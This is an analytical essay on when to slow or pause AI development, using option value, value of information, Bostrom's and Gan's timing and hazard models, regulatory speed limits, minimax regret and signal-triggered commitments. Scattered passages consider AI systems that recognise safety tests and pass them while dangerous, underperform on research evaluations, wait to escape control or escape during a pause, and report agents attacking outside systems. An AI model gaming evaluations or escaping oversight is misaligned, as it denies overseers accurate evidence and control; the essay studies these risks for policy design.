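In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible decision. Henry (1974) reached a similar conclusion in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

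Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam, either now or in ten years. The dam is worth 10 units per decade. The intact valley is worth 7 units in the first decade and either 0 or 20 in the second, with equal probability. If the government will learn nothing in the meantime, waiting brings 17 units over the two decades and building now brings 20, so it should build. But if it will know the valley's value by the start of the second decade, it can build the dam if that value is 0 and keep the valley if it is 20. Waiting then brings:

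7 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 22

The prospect of learning makes waiting worth 5 units more. This gain is the option value, which the OECD calls quasi-option value. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the government could remove the dam later and restore the valley for free, it would do better to build now. Hanemann (1989) points out in *Information and the concept of option value* that option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the value of information is only 2 units, because a government that expected to learn nothing would build at once and get 20.

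The argument applies to AI because nobody could undo a loss of control, whereas developers can usually end a delay when they choose. But delay can do permanent harm too, since people may die of diseases that AI would have helped cure, and a careful company may lose its lead to a careless one. Option value is a reason to wait only to the extent that going ahead is harder to reverse than waiting.

Even then, expecting to learn more does not always favour caution. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein gave a sufficient condition for this expectation to favour keeping options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds in more cases than economists had recognised, but fails if people strongly prefer to spread benefits evenly over time.

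For example, suppose a community has 100 tonnes of a mineral to use over two years. Next year it can put what remains into two processes, one of which quadruples the mineral's value while the other ruins it. If the community doesn't know which is which, it splits the mineral evenly and doubles its value overall. If it finds out in time, it quadruples the value. Suppose also that a year with benefit *x* is worth −1/*x*, so that a bad year counts heavily. The community should then use 59 tonnes this year if it won't find out and 67 if it will, because it expects a better second year and can leave less for it. Similarly, a government that expected reliable safety tests next year might reasonably accept more AI development now.

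### The price of a signal

In the invented example from earlier, a 12-month delay raises the chance of success from 0.58 to 0.79. Suppose success is worth 1 and the delay subtracts 0.15 because the benefits of AI arrive a year later. Going ahead is worth 0.58 and delaying is worth 0.64, so a planner with no further evidence should delay.

Now suppose the planner can find out *D*, the months of safety work needed, before choosing.

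| *D* | Probability | Worth of going ahead | Worth of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

A planner who knew *D* would go ahead if it were 3 and delay otherwise, for an average value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.685. Without knowing *D*, the planner would delay in every case, for an average value of 0.64, so knowing *D* is worth 0.685 − 0.64 = 0.045. The whole gain comes from the easy case, *D* = 3, where the planner avoids a needless delay.

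Knowing *T*, the months that takeoff leaves, would be worth slightly more, at 0.06. If *T* is 18, a 12-month delay never helps, and the planner could skip it. Knowing both numbers would be worth about 0.12. Information is most valuable when the decision is close. The value of knowing *D* peaks at 0.063 when the penalty for delay is 0.21, equal to the gain in the chance of success, and falls to zero when the penalty is zero or at least 0.3.

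A real test would reveal *D* only imperfectly. Suppose a model passes with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy, 0.3 if it is of middle difficulty and 0.1 if it is hard. The overall chance of a pass is 0.42. The planner does best to go ahead after a pass and delay after a failure. Compared with always delaying, this reduces the expected loss from delay by 0.42 × 0.15 = 0.063 but lowers the chance of success by 0.045, because some models that pass needed the extra time. The test is worth the difference, 0.018.

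If hard cases also pass with probability 0.9, perhaps because the model recognises the test, the test is worth nothing because the planner should delay whatever the result. Going ahead after a pass is then worth 0.54, while delaying is worth 0.56. The planner still learns something from the test, since a failure lowers the probability of the hard case from 0.30 to 0.09.

A delay is worth more if the planner can cut it short. Suppose its cost builds up evenly, at 0.0125 a month, and the planner learns *D* after six months. If *D* is 3 or 12, six months are enough, and development can resume. If *D* is 60, the planner waits another six. This policy is worth:

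0.7 × (1 − 0.075) + 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.15) = 0.69

Without learning, a fixed delay of six months is worth 0.625 and one of twelve months 0.64.

### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, regardless of what anyone builds. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. Some evidence about alignment fits this assumption, since theorists can work during a pause and researchers can keep studying existing models. But a developer may have to build a stronger model to find out how it behaves, and building it may be dangerous.

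The value of a signal sets an upper limit on the risk worth taking to get it. Suppose the company in the example can learn *D* only by training a stronger model, and that a catastrophe during training would leave it with nothing. Knowing *D* exactly raises the value of the decision from 0.64 to 0.685, which justifies a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 − 0.64/0.685, or 6.6 percent. The imperfect test justifies at most 2.7 percent, and the test that hard cases usually pass justifies none. A company that says it must build a dangerous model to learn about the danger should therefore be able to say which results would make it stop.

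Economic models of technology adoption give different advice partly because they assume that people learn about risks in different ways. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), as Joshua Gans summarises it in a companion preprint to his own 2025 paper, society learns about a technology's risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. In Gans's paper, people learn from using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

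Learning from use can favour speed. Suppose a new product has a hidden fault that harms one user in 10,000, and the maker withdraws it as soon as the first harm appears. On average, 10,000 people will have used it by then. That takes 100 days at 100 new users a day, and 10 days at 1,000 a day. The expected harm is the same, but faster adoption brings the benefits and the discovery sooner.

Now suppose each harm takes 30 days to become visible. The slow maker adds 3,000 users during that time and the fast maker adds 30,000. The expected number of people harmed is 1.3 with slow adoption and 4 with fast adoption. The case for speed also fails if the first harm is an irreversible catastrophe. Fast adoption is therefore a reasonable way to learn about visible and limited faults, such as wrong answers, but a poor way to learn whether a system is waiting for an opportunity to escape control.

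Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This is a good argument for learning by building in that period, but a weaker guide to the next period, because each experiment becomes more dangerous as capability rises.

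### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. A regulator wants to protect society, but the firm may know more than the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks, because others bear part of the harm or it gets a disproportionate share of the gains.

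They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance by each date, based on what the regulator has learned so far. To set the cap, the regulator works out how it would develop the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm pays no tax as long as it stays on or below that path.

Their first theorem is that no other system of limits, taxes or payments protects society better than this rule in the worst case, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows it. The regulator cannot rule out that the firm knows nothing extra. With such a firm, the regulator can do no better than steer development itself, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. The harder part of the proof is to show that the speed limit guarantees a result at least as good even when the firm has private information.

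Suppose society would gain 100 from a good technology and lose 100 from a bad one, while the firm would gain 100 or lose only 40. Society should go ahead if the probability that the technology is good exceeds 50 percent, but the firm wants to go ahead if that probability exceeds about 29 percent. If the firm holds back, its private information must be bad enough that society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore has to worry only about the firm going too fast, and a cap deals with that.

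The second theorem concerns time-consistent rules, which the regulator never has a reason to replace partway through, whatever has happened so far. A rule could fail this test because a firm speeds up or slows down to influence the regulator's later decisions, because the regulator has ruled out some of the possibilities that justified the rule, or because the regulator no longer wants to carry out a threat once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee.

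Other rules can give the same guarantee at the start. For example, a regulator might combine the same cap with a tax that falls as the firm approaches the cap. But this would encourage a firm that has privately learned bad news to keep going, so the regulator would later want to remove that incentive, which would leave just the speed limit.

These theorems support a form of rule, but do not show how fast AI should develop. To calculate the cap, the regulator needs a prior over how dangerous the technology is and must know what evidence each further step would bring. If its tests pass hard cases as often as easy ones and it doesn't know this, it will raise the cap when it shouldn't. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the risk that a cap could give the lead to a competitor.

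### State hazard and step hazard

Waiting has another cost if existing AI systems are already dangerous. Gan uses a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* between two kinds of hazard. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world, since each month gives it more chances to cause a catastrophe. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

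hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × capability gained per month) × *e*^(−*S*)

Slowing down spreads the same gain in capability over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Suppose an 18-month takeoff has an average state hazard of 0.02 a month and a total step hazard of 0.6. The cumulative hazard is 18 × 0.02 + 0.6 = 0.96, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−0.96), or 62 percent. If the takeoff lasts 36 months without any progress on safety, the cumulative hazard rises to 1.32 and the probability to 73 percent. If safety work in the extra time reduces that cumulative hazard by 27 percent, the probability returns to 62 percent, and if it halves the hazard, the probability falls to 48 percent.

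A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If developers pause for a year when the state hazard is 0.02 a month, they add 0.24 to the cumulative hazard. If the remaining hazard after the pause would otherwise be 0.96, they have to reduce it by a quarter to break even. If they pause earlier, when the state hazard is 0.002 a month, a reduction of 2.5 percent is enough.

If safety work is as productive as in Gan's scenario, devoting all computing power to it for a month would reduce the remaining hazard in this example by 0.20, ten times the state hazard of that month. If it is a tenth as productive, the reduction is 0.023, and the pause is barely worthwhile.

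An early pause adds less state hazard, and what developers learn during it protects more of the development that follows. But Gan notes that safety research may be more productive later, when researchers can study more capable models, and that its results then have less time to become outdated. An early pause therefore has a clear advantage if safety methods carry over from weak models to strong ones. Otherwise, developers should save much of the delay for later, even though each month of it is more dangerous.

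### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long to wait before launching superintelligence to maximize the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In his model, a failed launch kills everyone, and safety work reduces the risk of failure by a constant proportion each year.

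Waiting a year makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 percent of people die first. Let *m*₀ be the present death rate of 0.025 a year, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, about 0.0007, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk (not the returns to research). Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

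If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and *p*\* is 19 percent. A starting risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for other cases, with the value of *p*\* that his formula implies.

| Risk removed per year | Wait if the risk starts at 20 percent | At 50 percent | At 80 percent | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
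| 1 percent | None | None | 14.3 years | 69 percent |
| 10 percent | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 percent |

Long waits are best only if the initial risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. As the last column shows, the harder it is to make AI safer, the more risk people should accept, up to 97 percent if safety work achieves nothing.

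Bostrom concludes that several changes to his assumptions do not radically alter the overall picture. This is true if safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year. It falls to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and is 8.4 if extra years of life also become less valuable as people get more of them. But the best wait varies much more if alignment is harder and safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year. The same four cases then give no wait, 29 years, no wait and 4.4 years.

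### Going fast and then pausing

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work becomes much more productive once researchers have the finished system to study. In his scenarios, this work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for the next year, then slows down. Risk falls by about half over those 1.3 years. The best policy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

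This advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, for which there is no direct evidence. It also assumes that an undeployed system is safe to study. If a misaligned system could escape during the pause Bostrom recommends, waiting would expose developers to state hazard. The advice is strongest for a system that researchers can reliably contain and test.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. The system's initial risk could be any of seven equally likely values, from 1 to 99 percent. Developers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails the test equals its remaining risk. Under the best plan, they launch sooner after a series of passes and later after failures, instead of on a fixed date.

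Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06 and 3.58 percent. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduces the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Better evidence can therefore justify either more caution or less. But these gains depend on dangerous systems usually failing their tests. In the model, a system with a 95 percent risk of catastrophe fails 95 percent of the time. The model doesn't include systems that recognise when they are being tested.

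Bostrom does not treat his results as a policy recommendation, partly because a real pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Research could also move to less careful developers, or chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads last only a few months, which would rule out most of the longer waits in his table.

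### Whose lives count

Critics object mainly to counting only people alive today. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the kind of acceleration that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A LessWrong reader of the paper argued that its choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have risked human extinction for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this framework as the whole of ethics and wanted to work out what one part of a more complex view implies.

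The best time to launch depends heavily on this choice. Suppose instead that the aim is for humanity to survive, that the chance of extinction without superintelligence is 0.1 percent each year, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. If 0.001 replaces the death rate and safety work still removes 10 percent of the launch risk each year, people should launch when the launch risk has fallen to 0.9 percent instead of 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, they should wait about 38 years instead of 9.4. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which presents an earlier model with this kind of aim, also found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more.

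Most people probably care about both their own lives and humanity's future, so neither calculation alone determines how long to wait. Bostrom is right that delay leads to deaths and that planners should count them. But two planners with the same beliefs about difficulty and speed could still choose launch dates decades apart if they weigh present lives and humanity's future differently, and no safety test would resolve that disagreement.

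## Rules set before the unknowns are known

A regulator may have to write a rule for AI companies while experts still disagree about how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff would be. Maximising expected value requires a probability for every case, and a regulator that adopts one group's probabilities may not persuade the others. Some methods avoid this problem by requiring only a list of the possible cases.

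### Choosing without probabilities

In the invented example, safety work needs 3, 12 or 60 months, and takeoff leaves 6, 18 or 48 months to do it. Success is worth 1, and each month of delay subtracts 0.0125. Without probabilities, the planner has nine possible cases and no reason to weight one above another.

One method is to choose the action with the best worst-case result. Going ahead without delay guarantees only 0, because the company fails in some cases. A 12-month delay guarantees only −0.15, because the company may lose 0.15 by delaying and still fail. A 54-month delay is long enough in every case, so it guarantees 1 − 0.675 = 0.325. A company following this method would therefore wait 54 months, even though it needs no delay in five of the nine cases.

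Minimax regret, which dates to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage, is less extreme. An action's regret in a given case is how far it falls short of the best action for that case. Suppose safety work needs 60 months and takeoff leaves 18. A planner who knew this would delay by 42 months and get 0.475. A 12-month delay gives −0.15, so its regret is 0.625. That is the largest regret for a 12-month delay in any of the nine cases. Every other length of delay has a higher maximum regret, so the rule selects 12 months.

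| Delay | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected value with the earlier probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.925 | 0.58 |
| 12 months | −0.15 | 0.625 | 0.64 |
| 42 months | −0.525 | 0.85 | 0.385 |
| 54 months | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

Here minimax regret and expected value both favour 12 months. If the planner thought easy alignment likely enough, expected value would favour going ahead, but minimax regret would still favour 12 months.

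Robust decision making starts with a standard that a plan should meet. Analysts test the plan against many cases, find those in which it fails and revise it. If the standard is a result of at least 0.8, a 12-month delay meets it in seven cases, going ahead meets it in five, and a 54-month delay never does. The 12-month plan fails when safety work needs 60 months and takeoff leaves 6 or 18 months. The planner could add a review at the end of the 12 months that could extend the delay if the safety work is far behind. This method is good for improving plans, but someone still has to choose the standard, and analysts can change the number of successes by splitting one case into two.

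### Which cases to admit

Critics object that the answers depend on which cases the planner includes. Suppose someone adds a tenth, unlikely case, in which safety work needs 90 months and takeoff leaves 6. The 84-month delay required would subtract 1.05, more than success is worth. Every delay could now end below zero, so the choice with the best guaranteed result changes from a delay of four and a half years to no delay.

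Minimax regret still gives a 12-month delay after this addition, but it is sensitive to other changes. If the planner goes back to the nine cases and rules out the most dangerous one, where safety work needs 60 months and takeoff leaves 6, the delay with the smallest maximum regret rises from 12 months to 42, because 42 months is long enough in every remaining case. Expected value is highest at 12 months with or without that case, and adding a tenth case with a probability of 1 percent would not change this.

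The reply is that an expected-value planner also decides which cases to consider, by giving the others a probability of zero. People who disagree about every probability may still agree that some cases are too extreme to plan for. They can also publish a guarantee together with the limit it depends on, so everyone knows what evidence would overturn it.

This reply works if the advice changes gradually as the limit moves, but it is weak if the advice reverses at a limit nobody can locate, as happens with the tenth case. A regulator should therefore calculate the rule for several limits and be suspicious of any guarantee that depends on excluding a case only slightly worse than the ones it covers.

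### Four options for pacing

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four kinds of rule that the American government could impose:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models and could, for example, have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.
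- **A lag.** Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate each company's danger, and the government caps it at, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The percentages and the nine months are examples. The group would start with a pause, because that needs the least preparation, and move towards the limit on risk, which the group considers best in principle. It recommends choosing either minimum shares or a lag, not both.

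Safety research can also advance capability, as RLHF did, so someone would have to decide what counts towards the minimum safety share. The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these decisions by making companies publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used its safety share to improve capability would then be helping its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

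Someone who doubts that a fast takeoff is possible may still accept the lag. Like Amodei's suggested waiting period, it slows only the progress that comes from AI doing research, so they should expect it to have little effect on overall progress.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total computing power a company uses for its own research and development. This is stricter than capping the share of the company's computing power that goes to research and development, because under a 5 percent cap, a company whose computing power quadruples in a year could also use four times as much for research and development.

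### A ceiling and a deadline

A government that slows its own companies usually promises the public that the danger will stay below some level, and promises people worried about foreign competitors that the delay will be short. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

His model has one leading company, which divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator caps the monthly hazard and requires each capability milestone to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline covers every milestone because a rival could overtake the company at any point. A guarantee has to hold at every level of safety productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

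In Gan's scenario, the last model of the takeoff would have a hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, high enough to make a catastrophe within weeks very likely. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, which is about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The unprotected hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times:

log₂(2.82 / 0.0492) = 5.84

At the productivity that Gan fits to his scenario, each halving takes 2.94 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety research, so the whole reduction takes:

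5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months

Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take 34.4 months and the company would break one of the promises. The lowest productivity at which it could finish in time is:

17.2 / 30 = 0.57 of the fitted value

No rule can guarantee both this ceiling and this deadline unless the regulator knows that productivity is at least 0.57. Even that may not be enough, because the calculation assumes the company spends all 30 months on safety research, and a company that did so would never build the last model.

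The result also illustrates the objection about admitted cases. If safety productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, no ceiling below 2.82 a month would be safe to promise. Gan accepts this and makes the lowest admitted productivity an explicit part of the guarantee, so regulators know what they need to find out.

### Learning first

Gan finds a policy, which he calls learn-then-replay, that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research and holds capability constant. It then follows the full-speed schedule one year late.

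The policy relies on computing power quadrupling during the year of learning. The company can then do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the other seven eighths for safety research for the rest of the takeoff.

At a productivity of 0.69, the first year reduces later hazard by a factor of 7.1, and safety research during the remaining 18 months reduces it by a further factor of 16.1, for a combined factor of about 114. The company needs twice the factor of 57 in the earlier calculation because that calculation left out step hazard. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has not found a policy that works or proved that none exists.

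At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If productivity is 0.69 instead, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is small because services are worth much more later, when computing power has grown and the models are better. Over the first two years customers lose everything, since the company serves nobody until the takeoff ends in month 30. This is a serious practical problem, and it makes Gan's assumption of steadily growing computing power doubtful, because a company without paying customers for two and a half years would need someone else to pay for its chips.

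Better evidence would make the guarantee less burdensome. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the company could limit its learning period to 7.5 months. It would then use 21 percent of its computing power for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services and about half of two-year services. At the fitted productivity, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

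The policy also assumes that what researchers learn from the first model protects against all later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful by the end of takeoff, learn-then-replay would need a productivity of 1.07, so following it would break a promise even at the fitted value. Many people who think alignment is hard expect this kind of loss.

If early knowledge fades and safety research also becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. But waiting can break the ceiling before the pause begins, and later safety work cannot undo that.

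### Where the numbers come from

Five of the scenario's inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures as examples and calls itself highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty:

- A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months.
- It has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.
- A limit on risk enforced by independent assessors would reduce that chance to about 40 percent.
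- There are three frontier companies.
- A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped.

Gan converts the 40 percent into a productivity by treating the system of assessors as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power standing still and safety research continuing at its usual share. This assumption produces the 8.3 percent monthly reduction in hazard mentioned earlier. The "fitted value" is therefore a guess about policy converted into a rate of research, and 0.57 is a fraction of that guess.

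Other forecasters give much lower chances of catastrophe. Gan reruns the scenario with a 5 percent chance at full speed and gets the same minimum productivities, 0.57 and 0.69, but only because he also lowers the ceiling from 0.0492 a month to 0.0018. With a 36-month takeoff, the minimum productivities fall to 0.50 and 0.59, while the share of five-year services lost to learn-then-replay rises to 43 percent.

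The method is more useful than these particular numbers. A regulator needs to know how far the hazard must fall, how quickly safety research can reduce it and how much time is available. If the reduction would take longer at that rate than the time available, the regulator should not make both promises.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

Rules that set shares of computing power give the same development dates however productive safety research is, but the danger depends on that productivity. A ceiling on monthly danger makes the dates depend on it instead. In one of Gan's simulations, the company slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling. This causes a delay of 12 months if safety research has the fitted productivity, 25 months if it has half that and 52 months if it has a quarter.

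Gan compares the rules under ten versions of how safety research might work. He adjusts each rule to cause a 12-month delay and keeps the full-speed chance of catastrophe at 75 percent. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off that chance, so a negative number means the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Range over ten versions |
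|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Only older models may do AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | −12.1 to 36.0 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 |

The ceiling can do harm because it slows the company late in the takeoff, when each extra month adds the most state hazard. A ceiling of 0.0492 a month would by itself allow a total risk of about 77 percent over 30 months. A regulator who cares about the total could limit cumulative hazard instead.

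The chance of catastrophe also depends on how the company obeys the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, the chance is 64.5 percent if the company slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, but 2 percent under learn-then-replay, which keeps the same ceiling. The table is therefore stronger evidence against slowing down late than against limits on risk in general.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers delay late in the takeoff, and criticises fixed shares for gaining most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It expects more capable AI to help greatly with alignment, which would make a month of delay worth more late in the takeoff than early. Gan's results partly support this. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe by 65.0 percentage points and minimum shares lower it by 63.2. The choice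 between the two rules depends on whether AI systems can be trusted to help with research when the danger is greatest.

A limit on risk is also harder for a government to enforce than fixed shares. Auditors can check how a company uses its chips, but a limit on risk depends on assessors' judgement. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessors to punish a company it disliked. Unlike fixed shares, though, a limit on risk rewards a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design. The AI Futures Project's example limit is very loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for instance, allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

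If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points and the lag by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the company would have more computing power when it resumed and would spend less time with each dangerous model. This reduction assumes that moving faster adds no danger beyond the fixed danger of each step.

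### The rule with the smallest regret

In his companion preprint, Gan applies minimax regret to the division of computing power. The regulator considers 13 versions of how safety research works. The versions differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing computing power, whether it also advances capability, and whether danger continues after takeoff. The regulator has to choose fixed shares before knowing which version is true.

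Gan tests 11,804 possible divisions. To qualify, a division must delay no milestone by more than 12 months and must not make customers lose too much in any version. In the main case, customers may lose services worth up to 11.5 percent of what they would receive during a full-speed takeoff. Regret is the difference between the chance of catastrophe under the chosen rule and the lowest chance the regulator could have reached by knowing the true version.

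If customers can use the computing power that capability research no longer needs after takeoff, the chosen rule gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the rule's regret rounds to 0.00. If customers cannot use that computing power, a different rule is best, and its regret is at most 0.15 points in those ten versions.

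Ignorance does so little harm in those versions because the regulator knows the dates and the cost of every rule in advance. It therefore knows which rules it can afford, and the safest of these is nearly always the same, whatever the unknowns turn out to be.

The exception is safety work that also advances capability. Gan assumes that each unit of computing power spent on safety then advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. Customers get better models sooner and lose less, so an informed regulator could afford more safety research. The fixed rule leaves that money unspent because it has to be affordable in every version. In the worst case, the chance of catastrophe is 36.2 percent under the fixed rule, while an informed regulator could have reduced it to 30.3 percent. Finding out whether safety work advances capability would remove this regret of 5.9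 points, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

A regulator still needs to know safety productivity when deciding whether to promise a ceiling, but may not need it to divide a fixed budget. A rule with low regret can also carry high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the chosen rule leaves a 97 percent chance of catastrophe, yet it has no regret because no rule within the budget does better.

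Restricting the regulator to constant shares does more harm than not knowing the productivity. In the scenario with the fitted productivity, the best constant rule that takes safety computing power only from customers leaves a 57.7 percent chance of catastrophe. The rule described earlier, which moves computing power to safety research early in the takeoff, leaves a 51 percent chance with the same loss to customers.

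Gan also asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. At this budget, capability research is the better source if it already uses more than 64 percent of a company's computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than paying customers. This suggests taking the extra computing power from capability research, though the 73 percent includes free users and internal use.

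### Commitments triggered by signals

A company or government can commit in advance to act if a specified signal appears, which lets it respond to later evidence in a way that a fixed rule does not. IFP, an American think tank, proposes this approach to pacing AI development. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources to other uses. People who disagree about how likely the danger is can support such a rule because it restricts little unless the signal appears.

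A trigger is only as reliable as the signal it depends on. In the invented example, the company could delay by 12 months only if an audit finds a serious fault. If models cannot recognise the audit, this rule is worth 0.646, slightly more than the 0.64 from always delaying. If models in the hardest cases recognise the audit and pass it 80 percent of the time, the rule is worth only 0.615, and the company would do better to always delay.

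The signal may also come too late. At full speed in Gan's scenario, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13.1, and three quarters of the total danger comes after month 15.1. If the government took three months to respond, a pause would start in month 16.1. By then, a pause with the usual share of safety research would add more danger than it removed, assuming the company resumed at its old pace. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that by the time people agree that AI has fully automated software engineering, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind.

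A company can drop a commitment before it ever has to act on it, as Anthropic did. Its earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new condition is a deadline in Gan's sense. A company that cannot keep both promises has to choose which one to break, and Anthropic decided in advance that safety would not always come first. This is more honest than making a promise it did not expect to keep, but it weakens the commitment in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

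After its agents attacked outside computer systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

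These pauses are evidence that a leading company will accept delay when it can see a failure and expects to fix it soon. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for a year, or stop over a danger that had not yet caused an incident. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and what would be enough to resume. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement among its 166 experts that neither companies nor governments should set such limits alone.

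Governments can make a trigger more reliable by preparing for it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that some preparation is worthwhile despite the uncertainty, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly designed bans. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments start now by testing the rules, beginning with a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent, and by arranging which auditors will work inside each company. It also warns that a company might train its models to do badly on tests of AI research to keep them below a threshold. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on research tasks and seeing whether its scores suddenly improve.

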